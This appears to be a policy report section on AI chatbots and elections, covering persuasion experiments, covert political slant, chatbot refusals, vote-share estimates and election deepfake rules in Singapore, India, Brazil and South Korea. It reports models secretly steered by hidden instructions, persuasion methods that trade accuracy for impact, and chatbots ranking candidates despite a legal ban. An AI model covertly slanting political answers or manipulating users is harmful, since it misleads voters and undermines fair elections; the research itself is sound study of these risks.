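| Election | Candidate the chatbot supported | Increase in intended votes for that candidate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Harris | 3.1 |
| United States, 2024 | Trump | 2.2 |
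| Canada, 2025 | Mark Carney | 8.4 |
| Canada, 2025 | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 |
| Poland, 2025 | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 |
| Poland, 2025 | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 |

These figures combine the effects of two chatbots that moved people in opposite directions. Comparing each person's answers before and after the conversation comes closer to the effect of a single chatbot. By that measure, the gains were 2.1 points for Harris, 1.4 for Trump, 5.0 for Carney and 7.2 for Poilievre. But this comparison has no control group, so some of the change could come from people saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

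The effects may be smaller in the United States because voters there already had firm opinions, especially about Trump. The chatbots also made a candidate's existing supporters more likely to vote, by 2.4 points for Harris supporters and 2.6 for Trump supporters, without discouraging the other side's supporters. A chatbot could therefore help an incumbent by raising turnout among supporters, even if it didn't change anyone's choice of candidate.

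### Whether chatbots persuade better than advertisements and people

Vargiu and Nai put the realistic effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. Chatbots have shown effects several times that size, but in paid surveys rather than real campaigns. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tested both in the same surveys, with about 10,400 Americans. In one experiment, a chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support for cheaper college tuition for undocumented immigrants by about 13 points, of which about 5 remained five weeks later. In the other, a newer model did no better than campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds.

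In a later experiment, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*) had AI models and people argue for the same British policies in typed conversations. Elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a non-political chat. The AI models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a debater, its advantage over debaters who had trained against it disappeared.

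The amount of text may also explain why Chen and colleagues found no such advantage. Their chatbots wrote fewer than 300 words in a typical conversation, about as many as the AI in the debating experiment wrote in a single reply. The human competition in their study was also video rather than typed messages, and video can move people in ways that typed messages can't.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive, and the cost in accuracy

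*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, with nearly 77,000 responses from British adults. Nineteen models argued for positions on 707 political issues. The average conversation lasted nine minutes and shifted agreement by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

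Post-training mattered more than size. The researchers estimate that training a model with 100 times as much computing power would add about 3.2 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their post-training were 3.5 points apart. They also had a small open-weight model draft at least 12 replies at each turn and send the one another model predicted would be most persuasive. This raised its effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. Neither a government nor an opposition party would need the best model to persuade people this effectively.

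Giving the models personal information about users added less than one point, so detailed records on citizens, such as the public-health databases Fidesz reportedly used for political messages, may not help an incumbent's chatbot much.

The most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence, but it made the models less accurate. The share of accurate claims by the newer GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62%. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinion by about 16 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in an average conversation.

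However, lying doesn't seem to make a chatbot more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. The errors seem to be a by-product of making many claims quickly. An incumbent could persuade people with a stream of true but one-sided facts, which would give fact-checkers little to correct. Users also don't reliably notice false claims. In the debating experiment, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relationship to whether people felt their partner had lied.

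### Slant that users did not ask for

People rarely use chatbots to argue about politics. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that seeking information, writing and processing documents made up 89.5% of users' political messages. Experiments on subtle slant are closer to this kind of use.

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher, Feng and colleagues recruited 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans. Each person used a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 without knowing that it might be biased. The researchers created the bias by adding hidden instructions to each message. A ministry could do much the same through a chatbot's standing instructions.

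Participants did two tasks, in random order. In one, they asked the model about obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. About 81% began with a question like "What is covenant marriage?" In the other, they played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services, and discussed their plan with the model. Democrats who used the conservative model cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal model raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6.

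These are large changes for such a short exchange, and they went against people's own party. But each combination of party and model had only about 50 people, the choices were hypothetical, and Fisher and colleagues measured opinions only in the same session. People may also give up a view about covenant marriage more easily than one about their president. The comparison group wasn't perfectly neutral either, since the unbiased model moved people of both parties towards the liberal position on some topics.

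A slanted answer can also be factually accurate. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026), 1,912 Americans read short accounts of a 1919 strike and a 1968 student protest, either from Wikipedia or in accurate summaries by GPT-4o. The model's ordinary summaries moved opinions 0.1 points in the liberal direction on a five-point scale, compared with Wikipedia. Summaries with a deliberate liberal slant moved them 0.21 points in that direction, and those with a conservative slant moved them 0.11 points in the conservative direction. These effects are small, but participants read only two short texts that were not written to persuade them.

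Models can shift voters' views even when nobody has instructed them to take a side. Aldahoul and Ibrahim (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, found that people who discussed a policy with a model shifted 3.5 percentage points towards the model's position. The effect was no smaller for people who followed the news or were interested in politics. In *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), Trump supporters tended to become less supportive of him after conversations in which models subtly favoured Joe Biden.

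People can encounter slanted AI text in search results without opening a chatbot. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports an experiment in which 2,004 people saw mock search results, some with an AI summary. Those who saw a summary reported attitudes and policy support closer to its position, and the summary changed attitudes more when it was at the top of the page.

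Writing tools can have a similar effect. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, ran two experiments with 2,582 people who wrote about public issues while a biased AI suggested how to finish their sentences. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The writers' opinions moved in the direction of the AI's bias, which most of them didn't notice. A slanted system that helps ministry staff draft letters could therefore influence their views.

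The evidence is less clear on whether noticing a bias protects people. In the budget experiment, participants who recognised the bias moved as much as those who didn't, but the researchers did not randomly assign who noticed it. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) tested this more directly by telling some participants before the conversation that the chatbot was biased against their party, which reduced the chatbot's effect by 28%. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a general warning also gave some protection.

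A chatbot known to belong to the ruling party would therefore probably persuade opposition voters less, but it could keep much of its influence. When a foreign model has picked up slant from state media, users have no known party affiliation to alert them to it.

### Refusals and missing facts

No published experiment seems to have assigned voters to a chatbot that withholds a politically damaging fact and then measured how they would vote. Studies of refusals, such as *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025), count what models decline to answer but don't measure how this affects users.

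If facts can win votes for a candidate, hiding them could cost a candidate votes, but the evidence for this is indirect and mixed. In Canada, when Lin and colleagues told some chatbots to avoid facts and evidence, Poilievre's gain fell from 7.2 points to 2.5. The same instruction made no clear difference for Carney or for either Polish candidate.

More information doesn't always change votes, either. Ash, Galletta and Opocher built BallotBot, a chatbot that answered questions from California's official guide to its November 2024 referendums. In the weeks around election day, they assigned some voters to BallotBot and others to an ordinary digital version of the guide. BallotBot users answered detailed questions better, but the chatbot had no clear effect on whether they reported voting or how they voted. However, both groups had access to the same facts, and an official guide doesn't contain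 news of a bribe.

The effect of a chatbot's omissions on voters is still mostly guesswork. An experiment could test it using a real but little-known inquiry into a politician. Researchers could assign voters to a chatbot that described the inquiry, one that refused to discuss it, one that left it out of an otherwise full answer, or one that played it down. They would then measure what people knew, whether they looked for information elsewhere and how they would vote.

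### Why a survey is not an election

Attention is the most obvious difference. Survey companies pay people to finish a conversation, and the median conversation in the debating experiment lasted 14 minutes. Chen and colleagues tried to recruit people through advertisements on Meta's platforms, but even an advertisement that offered $1 and was seen by 8,253 people led to only 73 conversations in which the user wrote at least two messages. Ethan Porter, a political scientist quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs?*, expects it to be "very hard to persuade people even to engage with these chatbots" outside experiments.

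This is a bigger obstacle for a campaign than for an incumbent. A ministry's chatbot or a popular national model already has users, who come for their own reasons and may also ask political questions. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* also found that politics made up a larger share of AI use in countries with more restricted media, where an incumbent faces fewer independent sources.

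Most experiments measure opinions immediately after a single conversation, but voters in a campaign also hear from the other side. If both parties used equally persuasive chatbots, their effects might largely cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies supplying the models would then have the power, because they could decide which positions a model argues for. A government with influence over those companies could use that influence against its rivals.

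The effects also fade. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months after the debating experiment and a related one. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. An incumbent would therefore gain most from conversations in the last days before a vote.

Outside an experiment, people choose which chatbots they use. A liberal randomly assigned a conservative chatbot might otherwise never open it, or might leave after one annoying answer. The results therefore apply most to services that people can't easily avoid or don't recognise as political.

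Finally, opinions are an imperfect guide to actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), 14,779 British adults could sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. But the chatbots that changed opinions most were not the ones that gained the most signatures, and the extra signatures came mainly from people who already sympathised with the cause. Opinion experiments may therefore overstate a chatbot's effect on votes, or miss its effect on turnout among existing supporters.

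### How many votes this could move

A simple formula gives a rough idea of the total effect:

change in the incumbent's vote share = u × p × s

The incumbent's gain in percentage points is u × p × s, where u is the share of voters who use the slanted chatbot, p is the share of those users who ask it about politics, and s is the average shift towards the incumbent, in percentage points, among those who ask. If 30% of voters use the chatbot, 20% of those users ask about politics, and the average shift is 3 points, the incumbent gains 0.30 × 0.20 × 3 = 0.18 percentage points.

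Lin and colleagues measured before-and-after changes in intended votes ranging from 1.4 points for Trump to 7.2 for Poilievre, which gives a range for s. The ranges for u and p are assumptions, because the experiments don't measure them. A fairly high p is possible even though political conversations are rare. In the WildChat data, about 1.7% of Chinese-language conversations opened with a request about Chinese politics. If such requests were spread evenly among users, someone who had 30 conversations would have about a 40% chance (1 − 0.983³⁰) of making at least one. In practice, a few enthusiasts probably make many of them, which would lower p.

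| Figure varied | Range | Gain in vote share, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Voters who use the chatbot (u) | 10% to 60% | 0.06 to 0.36 |
| Users who ask about politics (p) | 5% to 40% | 0.05 to 0.36 |
| Average shift (s) | 1.4 to 7.2 points | 0.08 to 0.43 |
| All three together | Lowest to highest | 0.007 to 1.7 |

If every vote gained comes from the main rival, the margin changes by twice the gain, so a gain of 0.18 points would change it by 0.36 points. This would not have reversed Poland's 2025 presidential run-off, which Nawrocki won by about 1.8 points, or the 2024 presidential vote in Wisconsin, which Trump won by about 0.9. It would have been far more than enough to reverse the 2000 result in Florida, where George W. Bush won by 537 votes out of about six million. With all three figures at their highest, the margin would change by about 3.5 points, which is enough to reverse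 all three of these results but far less than Fidesz's deficit of more than 16 points in 2026.

These estimated gains are probably too high, because they assume that a chatbot works as well in daily life as in a survey. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals what share of a video advertisement's effect in their survey would remain on YouTube. The median answer was 14%, and answers ranged from 1% to 60%. Applying 14% to the chatbot would reduce the gain from 0.18 points to 0.025, and the highest estimate from 1.7 points to 0.24. But the experts were judging advertisements that people have to sit through, and someone who asks a chatbot a question probably pays more attention to the answer.

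### Small effects and years of use

This evidence could mean that slanted chatbots matter little. Few people ask them about politics, much of any shift disappears within weeks, and voters have other sources of news. A fifth of a percentage point would decide very few elections. An incumbent would probably gain more votes from a popular tax cut or friendly television coverage than from a slanted chatbot, given that access to NTV reduced the vote share of Russia's government party by 8.9 points.

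On the other reading, a single conversation is the wrong thing to measure. Fisher asked in PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI can alter your political opinions*, "what happens when people interact with them for years?" If each conversation moves a person by s, and a share r of the accumulated shift survives until the next one, the total shift approaches s/(1 − r). With a shift of 3 points per conversation, one conversation a month and a third of the effect surviving each month, the total approaches 4.5 points. With one conversation a week and the same rate of decay, r is about 0.76 and the total approaches 12.5 points.

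The weekly figure is almost certainly too high, because it is calculated as if the fiftieth conversation were as persuasive as the first. People who have heard an argument many times learn less from hearing it again, and some will start to distrust the chatbot. But the effect seems to fade more slowly over time. If two-thirds of it disappeared every month, less than 1% would remain after five months, but in the debating experiment 14% of the AI's effect remained after 5 to 10 months.

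Research on older media gives some support to the idea that influence builds up slowly. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) notes that recent studies tracking media effects over time support a long-term influence on attitudes and behaviour, and cites work on English tabloids and hostility to the European Union. This may apply less to chatbots, which mostly respond only when prompted.

An experiment could settle much of this by giving regular users either a slanted or a neutral chatbot for a year and checking their opinions every month. Researchers would have to tell participants at the outset that their chatbot might be biased, which could weaken the effect. The longest follow-up so far, at 5 to 10 months, measured the remaining effect of brief conversations held during a survey, not the effect of daily use.

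## AI and platform rules during election campaigns

The effect of a chatbot conversation on voters fades, so the period just before a vote matters most, and several countries have special rules on AI for that period. The rules aim to protect voters from deception, but a government that controls what counts as deceptive could use them to remove its opponents' material.

### Singapore's narrow ban and its ministers' broader power

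In October 2024, Singapore's parliament banned online election advertising that realistically shows candidates saying or doing things they never said or did, but left accurate but damaging videos legal. According to the digital ministry's summary, *New Legal Measures to Uphold Integrity of Online Advertising During Elections*, the ban runs from the writ that starts an election until polling closes.

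Candidates who appear in a fake can ask the Returning Officer, who runs the election, to review it, but they must sign a formal declaration, according to the trade magazine Marketing-Interactive (2025). A candidate who knowingly makes a false declaration commits an offence. The officer can order the publisher, the social media company or the internet provider to remove or block the material. A social media company that disobeys faces a fine of up to S$1 million, Mothership (2024) reports, and anyone else faces a fine of up to S$1,000, up to 12 months in prison, or both.

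Hamzah (2024) notes in *Stricter advertising rules for next general election* that the prime minister appoints the Returning Officer. The incumbent's appointee would therefore rule on an opposition candidate's complaint. But the officer has to answer a fairly simple factual question, and the candidate has already sworn to the answer. This leaves less room for bias than a test such as "harm to the nation's image".

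Singapore's law banning deepfakes of candidates first applied in a general election in May 2025. It also protected prospective candidates who had paid their deposit and agreed to be named, according to *Law banning deepfakes of candidates in place for first time in GE2025* (Chelvan and Chan, 2025). The ruling People's Action Party won 87 of 97 seats with 65.6% of the vote, International IDEA reports. Digital minister Josephine Teo said most of the campaign's AI-generated content was light-hearted, according to Marketing-Interactive. There seems to be no public record of a removal order under the law during the campaign, so we don't know whether the officer would treat both sides alike.

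A fake from April 2025 showed a former president, Halimah Yacob, criticising the government. The law didn't cover it because she wasn't a candidate, so she went to the police. The opposition MP He Ting Ru had supported the law but questioned other gaps, including its exemptions for news agencies and private messages (He (2024), in *Elections Integrity of Online Advertising (Amendment) Bill*).

The government has a much broader power under POFMA, Singapore's 2019 law against online falsehoods. The law lets ministers order a correction to any statement they consider false, if the order is in the public interest. In a parliamentary answer reproduced in the Leader of the Opposition's *Recourse for political candidates affected by deepfake or fake news* (2024), the government confirmed that it could use POFMA against faked election material and block content that poses serious harm. During a campaign,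 senior civil servants chosen by the ministers take over this power.

People who receive an order under Singapore's Pofma law must first ask the minister to cancel it, and can then appeal to the High Court. Singapore Law Watch's *Govt to continue studying if levers beyond Pofma are needed* reports that recipients made 17 requests to cancel or vary an order in the law's first five years. Thirteen failed. Three that asked only for changes succeeded because the recipients could not comply for technical reasons. Eight of the 13 recipients whose requests failed then appealed. The courts dismissed six of the appeals, one recipient withdrew, and the Singapore Democratic Party, an opposition party, won in part. The government then issued the party a new correction order.

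This record could mean that ministers mostly chose clear falsehoods, or that judges mostly deferred to ministers. Appeals can also be too slow for an election campaign. When the government introduced POFMA, it promised that the High Court could hear an appeal in as little as nine days, but the 2025 campaign lasted only nine days. The Singapore Democratic Party received its orders in December 2019 and got its final judgment in 2021, after a general election.

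### India's three-hour deadlines

The Election Commission of India regulates what parties publish. In May 2024 it told parties to take down deepfakes (realistic AI-made fakes of a person) within three hours of learning about them. In October 2025, before the state election in Bihar, it told parties to put a label covering at least a tenth of the screen on AI-generated images and videos.

The panel that recommends the commissioners consists of the prime minister, a minister the prime minister picks, and the leader of the opposition, so the government can always outvote the opposition. Parliament created this panel in 2023. Earlier that year, the Supreme Court had ordered an interim panel with the chief justice in place of the minister.

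The information technology ministry regulates platforms. In March 2024 it briefly demanded that companies get permission for unreliable AI models. Its February 2026 rules require platforms to label realistic synthetic content and to remove unlawful content within three hours, down from 36, of a court order or a notice from an authorised official. These rules apply all year and cover far more than elections.

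A platform that misses the three-hour deadline can lose its protection from liability. Three hours gives it little time to check whether the content is unlawful, and no realistic chance to ask a court first. The person who posted the content can go to a High Court afterwards, but by then the election may be over. The short deadline is defensible when the content is plainly false, because voters would benefit from quick removal of a convincing fake on polling day. It is much harder to defend when an official has to judge whether a satirical video of the prime minister is unlawful.

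### Brazil's electoral court

In Brazil, the judges of the Superior Electoral Court (TSE) both write and enforce the campaign rules. Three of the court's seven members come from the Supreme Court and two from another high court. Brazil's president chooses the other two from a Supreme Court shortlist of lawyers. When Brazilians voted in October 2026, incumbent President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's main opponent was Flávio Bolsonaro, the son of Lula's predecessor, Jair Bolsonaro. The TSE's president was Nunes Marques, whom Jair Bolsonaro had appointed to the Supreme Court.

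The court had banned deepfakes that help or harm a candidate in 2024. The English text in TSE (2026) makes clear that the ban applies even if the person shown has consented. TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026), adopted in March, added several rules:

- Nobody may publish new AI-made content using the image, voice or words of a candidate or public figure from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it, even with a label.
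- Platforms must remove some material without waiting for a court order, including unproven claims that discredit the voting machines. They must tell the user why, and the user can appeal to the platform or ask a court to restore the post.
- If a fake is too hard for the complainant to prove, a judge can require the person who published it to show how they used AI and that the information is true.

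The third rule helps a candidate who has no access to the original files. It could also hurt a volunteer who forwarded a video without knowing how it was made, while a large party can keep records and pay lawyers. In *Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet* (2026), Boselli, Nóbrega and other civil-society researchers call the resolution a mixture of important advances and problematic points.

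Judges can also act without a complaint, as Justice Dias Toffoli explained in TSE's *Boletim da Diretoria de Assuntos Internacionais* (2026). This is a lot of power for a court that wrote the rules itself. But the incumbent does not control the court, which ruled for the opposition in several AI cases in 2026. In June it ordered the removal of an AI-generated image that falsely linked Flávio Bolsonaro to the banker Daniel Vorcaro, according to OECD's *Brazilian Electoral Court Orders Removal of AI-Generated Deepfake Image* (2026). In July Lula's Workers' Party brought its own complaint over AI videos attacking the president, according to OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Used in Political Attack Against Lula in Brazil* (2026).

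The most contested case concerned Jair Bolsonaro, who was serving a 27-year sentence for leading a coup attempt. At his party's convention in July, an AI-generated version of him urged people to support his son Flávio. Nunes Marques and the Supreme Court justice Alexandre de Moraes disagreed about whether the rules allowed this, according to Correio Braziliense (2026). On 1 September the electoral court voted 4–3 not to punish Flávio, because the party had shown the video at a private event before his candidacy was official. AP's *Brazil's electoral court sets new standards for AI deepfakes* (2026) reports that the judges also voted 5–2 to define deepfakes broadly, covering realistic AI-made images or speech of any living, dead or fictional person.

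More than 50 other cases depended on that decision, according to Jornal de Brasília's *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes e pode impactar mais de 50 ações* (2026). The campaigns therefore learned exactly what the ban covered about a month before the first round on 4 October.

The rules did not keep deepfakes out of the campaign. Meio News' *Deepfakes circulam nas redes durante campanha eleitoral mesmo com proibição* (2026) reports that researchers found 554 in the first 40 days, and that only 371 of the 920 AI-related items they examined had a label. *Plataformas mantêm anúncios e recomendações políticas irregulares no dia da votação* (Melo, 2026) reports that platforms were still showing irregular political advertisements on voting day, including scams that imitated the electoral court and told people they could vote online.

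By the first round of Brazil's 2026 election, the electoral courts had received more than 9,500 cases about disinformation and digital campaigning, compared with 3,400 at the same point in 2022 (Spagnuolo, *Processos sobre desinformação e propaganda digital triplicam nas eleições de 2026*, 2026). Most of these cases may not have involved AI. Correio do Povo's *Decisões sobre deepfakes na Justiça Eleitoral crescem 356% em 2026* (2026) reports only 403 decisions on deepfakes since 2020, although they rose by 356% in 2026. According to The Rio Times' *Brazil Election A.I. Rules Tighten but Leave Key Gaps* (2026), legal experts warn that the fines are too low to deter abuse and that it is unclear how the rules apply to private messaging apps.

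Such decisions can be hard for outsiders to check. DFRLab's *Brazil’s electoral deepfake law tested as AI-generated content targeted local elections* (2024), a study of the ban's first use, could not obtain the original material in a fifth of its cases. If a court removes a video and nobody keeps a public copy, researchers can't tell whether the judges applied the same standard to both sides.

Lula won the run-off on 25 October. Flávio Bolsonaro refused to concede and asked for an annulment after a last-minute decision to extend voting by two hours caused chaos at some polling places, according to PBS News' *Incumbent Lula is declared winner of Brazil's election as Bolsonaro rejects results* (2026). Nobody seems to have measured whether the AI rules affected the result.

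### What chatbots told Brazilian voters

Brazil's March resolution also bans chatbots from ranking, recommending or favouring candidates, even when a user asks. A month later, chatbots were still answering "who is the best candidate?", according to AFP's report *Chatbots at the ballot box* (The Star, 2026).

*Boca de IA* (2026), by the Rio de Janeiro technology institute ITS Rio, tested seven chatbots before the ban and again about two months after it. The researchers opened a new free account on each service and asked about the presidential race and the races for governor in five states, starting a new conversation for each question.

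| Chatbot | Answers that ranked candidates, March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 0% | 100% |
| ChatGPT | 82% | 91% |
| Gemini | 91% | 91% |
| Perplexity | 100% | 91% |
| Grok | 100% | 82% |
| Claude | 17% | 55% |
| DeepSeek | 73% | 36% |
| Average | 66% | 78% |

The ban is unlikely to have caused the rise in ranking. Without Meta AI, the average would have fallen, and Meta replaced that chatbot's underlying model in April. The sample is also small. Each chatbot answered about a dozen questions once, so a single answer moves its score by 8 or 9 percentage points.

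ITS Rio defined ranking very broadly, because no court had yet interpreted the ban. It counted a response in which Claude refused to name a best candidate but then listed the leading names in the polls. Grok came much closer to a recommendation when asked about crime. It advised the user to consider Ronaldo Caiado, who it said had the best proven record of reducing violence in a state. Perplexity supported its comparison of the candidates with odds from Polymarket, a foreign betting site whose election contracts are illegal in Brazil.

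Factual errors were less common, appearing in about 4% of answers in both rounds. The worst came in March, when Perplexity denied that Brazil was holding a presidential election in 2026. In May the errors were mostly out-of-date facts, such as giving a politician's former party.

None of this suggests that the chatbots favoured Lula because he was in office. Perplexity's betting odds put Flávio Bolsonaro ahead. The chatbots more consistently favoured candidates who were already doing well, since few of them mentioned three low-polling candidates from small left-wing parties.

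### South Korea's 90-day ban

South Korea bans election campaigning with deepfakes for 90 days before a vote. At other times campaigns can use labeled deepfakes, a compromise that a parliamentary subcommittee approved unanimously (The Asia Business Daily's *'Deepfake Election Campaign' Ban Law Passes Subcommittee of Political Reform Special Committee*). Offenders face up to seven years in prison or a fine of up to 50 million won, about $34,000 (The Asia Business Daily's *From Next Year's General Election, 'Ban on Deepfake Election Campaigns'*).

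The National Election Commission enforces the ban. The president appoints three of its nine members, parliament elects three and the chief justice nominates three, so an incumbent cannot fill it alone. The commission asks websites to delete material. The website or the author can object within three days, but the objection goes to the same commission.

The commission found 129 illegal deepfakes in less than three weeks in early 2024, shortly after the ban began, according to The Korea Herald's *Election watchdog busts political deepfakes ahead of South Korea's April general election* (2024). Before the local elections of June 2026, it requested 8,832 deletions but issued only 32 warnings, filed two criminal complaints and requested one investigation, according to Daum's *Deepfakes, real votes*. One complaint, from February, concerned a candidate who withdrew two weeks later.

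There is some evidence that the commission protects both sides. During the 2025 presidential election, it reported three people, including YouTubers, for faked material showing both main candidates, Lee and Kim, in prison uniforms (The Asia Business Daily's *Election Commission Files First Complaint Over Deepfake Electioneering*). But one complaint about images of both candidates isn't evidence of how the commission treats material that hurts only one of them. The commission would have to publish its deletion requests by party to show that.

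The ban is also vaguer in practice than its wording suggests. The Asia Business Daily's *Fake Videos Created with 'Deepfake' Related to Presidential Election Prohibited* reports that the commission met web portals and chatbot companies before a presidential election and told them that content with even a slight possibility of misleading voters would break the law. A company that applies this standard literally will delete parody along with deceptive content.

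The government has a role too, because police and prosecutors handle the criminal cases. In April 2026 the prime minister, Kim Minseok, appeared with the justice and interior ministers to promise the harshest punishment the law allows (The Asia Business Daily (2026)). Ministers can reasonably warn people against breaking the law, but prosecutors may also learn from such warnings which cases their superiors care about.

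### AI videos made by governing parties

A governing party gains an unfair advantage if officials punish the opposition's misleading AI videos and ignore the governing party's. Making such a video does not necessarily involve public powers, since rival parties can buy the same software.

The best-documented test of this comes from Brazil. In June 2026 Lindbergh Farias, a congressman from Lula's party, posted an AI-made video of a football match in which Lula's team beat Flávio Bolsonaro's. The caption linked the Bolsonaro family to organised crime. The opposition complained, and Justice André Mendonça, another Bolsonaro appointee, ordered Farias to remove the post within 24 hours because the figures looked real and the video had no clear label (TSE, *Referendo na Medida Liminar na Representação nº 0601093-32.2026.6.00.0000*, 2026). Farias could still criticise his opponents as harshly as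 he liked, and could post the video again with a label.

On 14 August all seven judges upheld the order, including the three whom Lula had appointed to the electoral court or the Supreme Court. Mendonça had refused the opposition's request to block copies automatically across platforms, because this could also remove legitimate criticism and journalism. The court was careful but slow. Its full ruling came two months after the post, and the video already had more than 30,000 views by the time of the complaint.

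In Hungary, Fidesz and its allies used AI-generated material extensively before losing the April 2026 election. In October 2025 Viktor Orbán's political director, Balázs Orbán, shared a fake video in which the opposition leader, Péter Magyar, appeared to announce pension cuts. Magyar said he would file a criminal complaint. In February 2026 Fidesz published an AI-generated film in which a little girl waits for her father while soldiers execute him in a war.

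Hungary had no specific campaign rule against either video, and the EU's labelling duties for deepfakes did not apply until August. Singapore's law would probably have covered the pension video during a campaign, because the video showed a candidate saying something they had not said. The law would not have covered the execution video, which showed no candidate. A ban that covers only faked candidates therefore still allows an incumbent to frighten voters with other AI-generated content.

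Two AI-made videos posted in India in September 2025 allow a rough comparison of how courts treated the opposition and the governing party. The Bihar branch of Congress, the main national opposition party, posted one showing Prime Minister Narendra Modi's late mother scolding him, and the Patna High Court ordered its removal a week later. The Assam branch of Modi's party, the BJP, posted the other, which showed Muslims taking over the state if the BJP lost power. About three weeks later, the Supreme Court asked the party to respond to a petition for the video's removal but did not order it removed at that hearing.

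Two cases are too few to show favouritism, and different courts were considering different legal claims, although the contrast looks suspicious because the BJP governed both Assam and the country. Both parties had also posted their videos before the official campaigns began. The Election Commission has much less power over parties during that period, so a party that knows the dates can publish its worst material early.

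In October 2025, before the American midterms, the campaign committee for Senate Republicans, who held the majority, posted an AI-made video of the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, appearing to speak a quote he had given to a news outlet. The video had a small AI label, and no federal law specifically banned it.

### Refusing every election question

AI companies can avoid accusations of bias by having their chatbots decline election questions. Google restricted Gemini's answers about elections in 2024, and Meta AI blocked such questions in ITS Rio's first test. Even when these refusals apply equally to every party, they can disadvantage lesser-known parties because voters know less about them to begin with.

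Suppose 95% of voters know what the incumbent stands for and 60% know what the challenger stands for. If a tenth of the voters who don't know a candidate's positions would ask a chatbot about them, honest answers would inform 0.5% of all voters about the incumbent and 4% about the challenger. If the chatbot refuses to answer questions about either candidate, the challenger loses eight times as many chances to reach a voter as the incumbent does.

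The incumbent can also benefit from how a company defines an election question. A filter may block a question about the challenger's transport policy because it mentions a candidate, but allow one about what the transport ministry has built. The chatbot would then describe the government's achievements as ordinary facts and refuse to describe the challenger's policy.

But voters who learn more about a challenger may like that person less. Refusals could also hurt an incumbent whose government has a good but little-known record, or protect a challenger with a scandal. In Hungary in 2026, both leaders were so well known that refusing to introduce them would probably have mattered little.

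Answering questions can favour established candidates too, as ITS Rio's results suggest. A little-known candidate gains nothing from a chatbot that lists only the poll leaders. The fairest simple answer would probably list every registered candidate in a neutral order and link to each one's programme, although someone who asked for the "best" candidate might find this unhelpful.

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how a general refusal affects the vote. The BallotBot experiment in California doesn't settle the question, because it concerned referendums rather than candidates. Meta AI's change offered a better opportunity, because researchers could have asked its regular users in March and again in May which candidates they knew, and compared them with users of a chatbot that had answered throughout.

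### Fixed rules and official discretion

A fixed rule is harder to abuse than one that depends on an official's opinion, but its neutrality still depends on the people who apply it. The table compares the rules on both points.

| Rule | What someone has to decide | Who decides | Who chooses them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's ban on faked candidates | Did the candidate really say or do this? | Returning Officer | Prime minister |
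| Singapore's falsehoods law, during a campaign | Is the statement false, and is a correction in the public interest? | Senior civil servants | Ministers |
| India's 2026 platform rules | Is the content unlawful? | Courts or authorised officials | The government, in the case of officials |
| Brazil's 72-hour ban | Is this new AI-made content about a candidate or public figure? | Electoral judges and platforms | Mostly higher courts, in the case of judges |
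| South Korea's 90-day ban | Could voters mistake this for reality? | Election commission | President, parliament and chief justice |

Brazil's 72-hour ban comes closest to binding everyone equally, because nobody has to decide whether the content is true or harmful. It also covers honest and labelled material, which restricts free speech, though only for a few days. India's rules and Singapore's falsehoods law give governments the most discretion. An incumbent could misuse either without breaking its terms, by acting quickly against opponents' false statements and slowly against its own party's.

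Even a fixed rule can disadvantage one side more than the other. An incumbent can appear on television every day, while a small party may be unable to produce video without AI. The difference is greatest when the opposition's leader is in prison. Before Pakistan's election in February 2024, the party of the jailed former prime minister Imran Khan campaigned with an AI version of his voice, which he had approved. Brazil's ban would forbid this during a campaign, even with the speaker's consent. The ban protects voters from invented endorsements, but if a government had jailed its main rival to win an election, it would also help keep that rival silent.

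## Legal and institutional safeguards

Campaign rules mostly restrict what parties and platforms publish. A ministry could change its own chatbot, or punish a supplier for an unwelcome answer, without breaking these rules, so voters also need rules that bind the government. No country seems to have a full set of such rules for AI. The closest precedent is the European Media Freedom Act, an EU law meant to stop governments from controlling news media through money, appointments and licences. Most of it has applied since 8 August 2025, so there is some early evidence of whether governments obey it.

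### Several suppliers and published contracts

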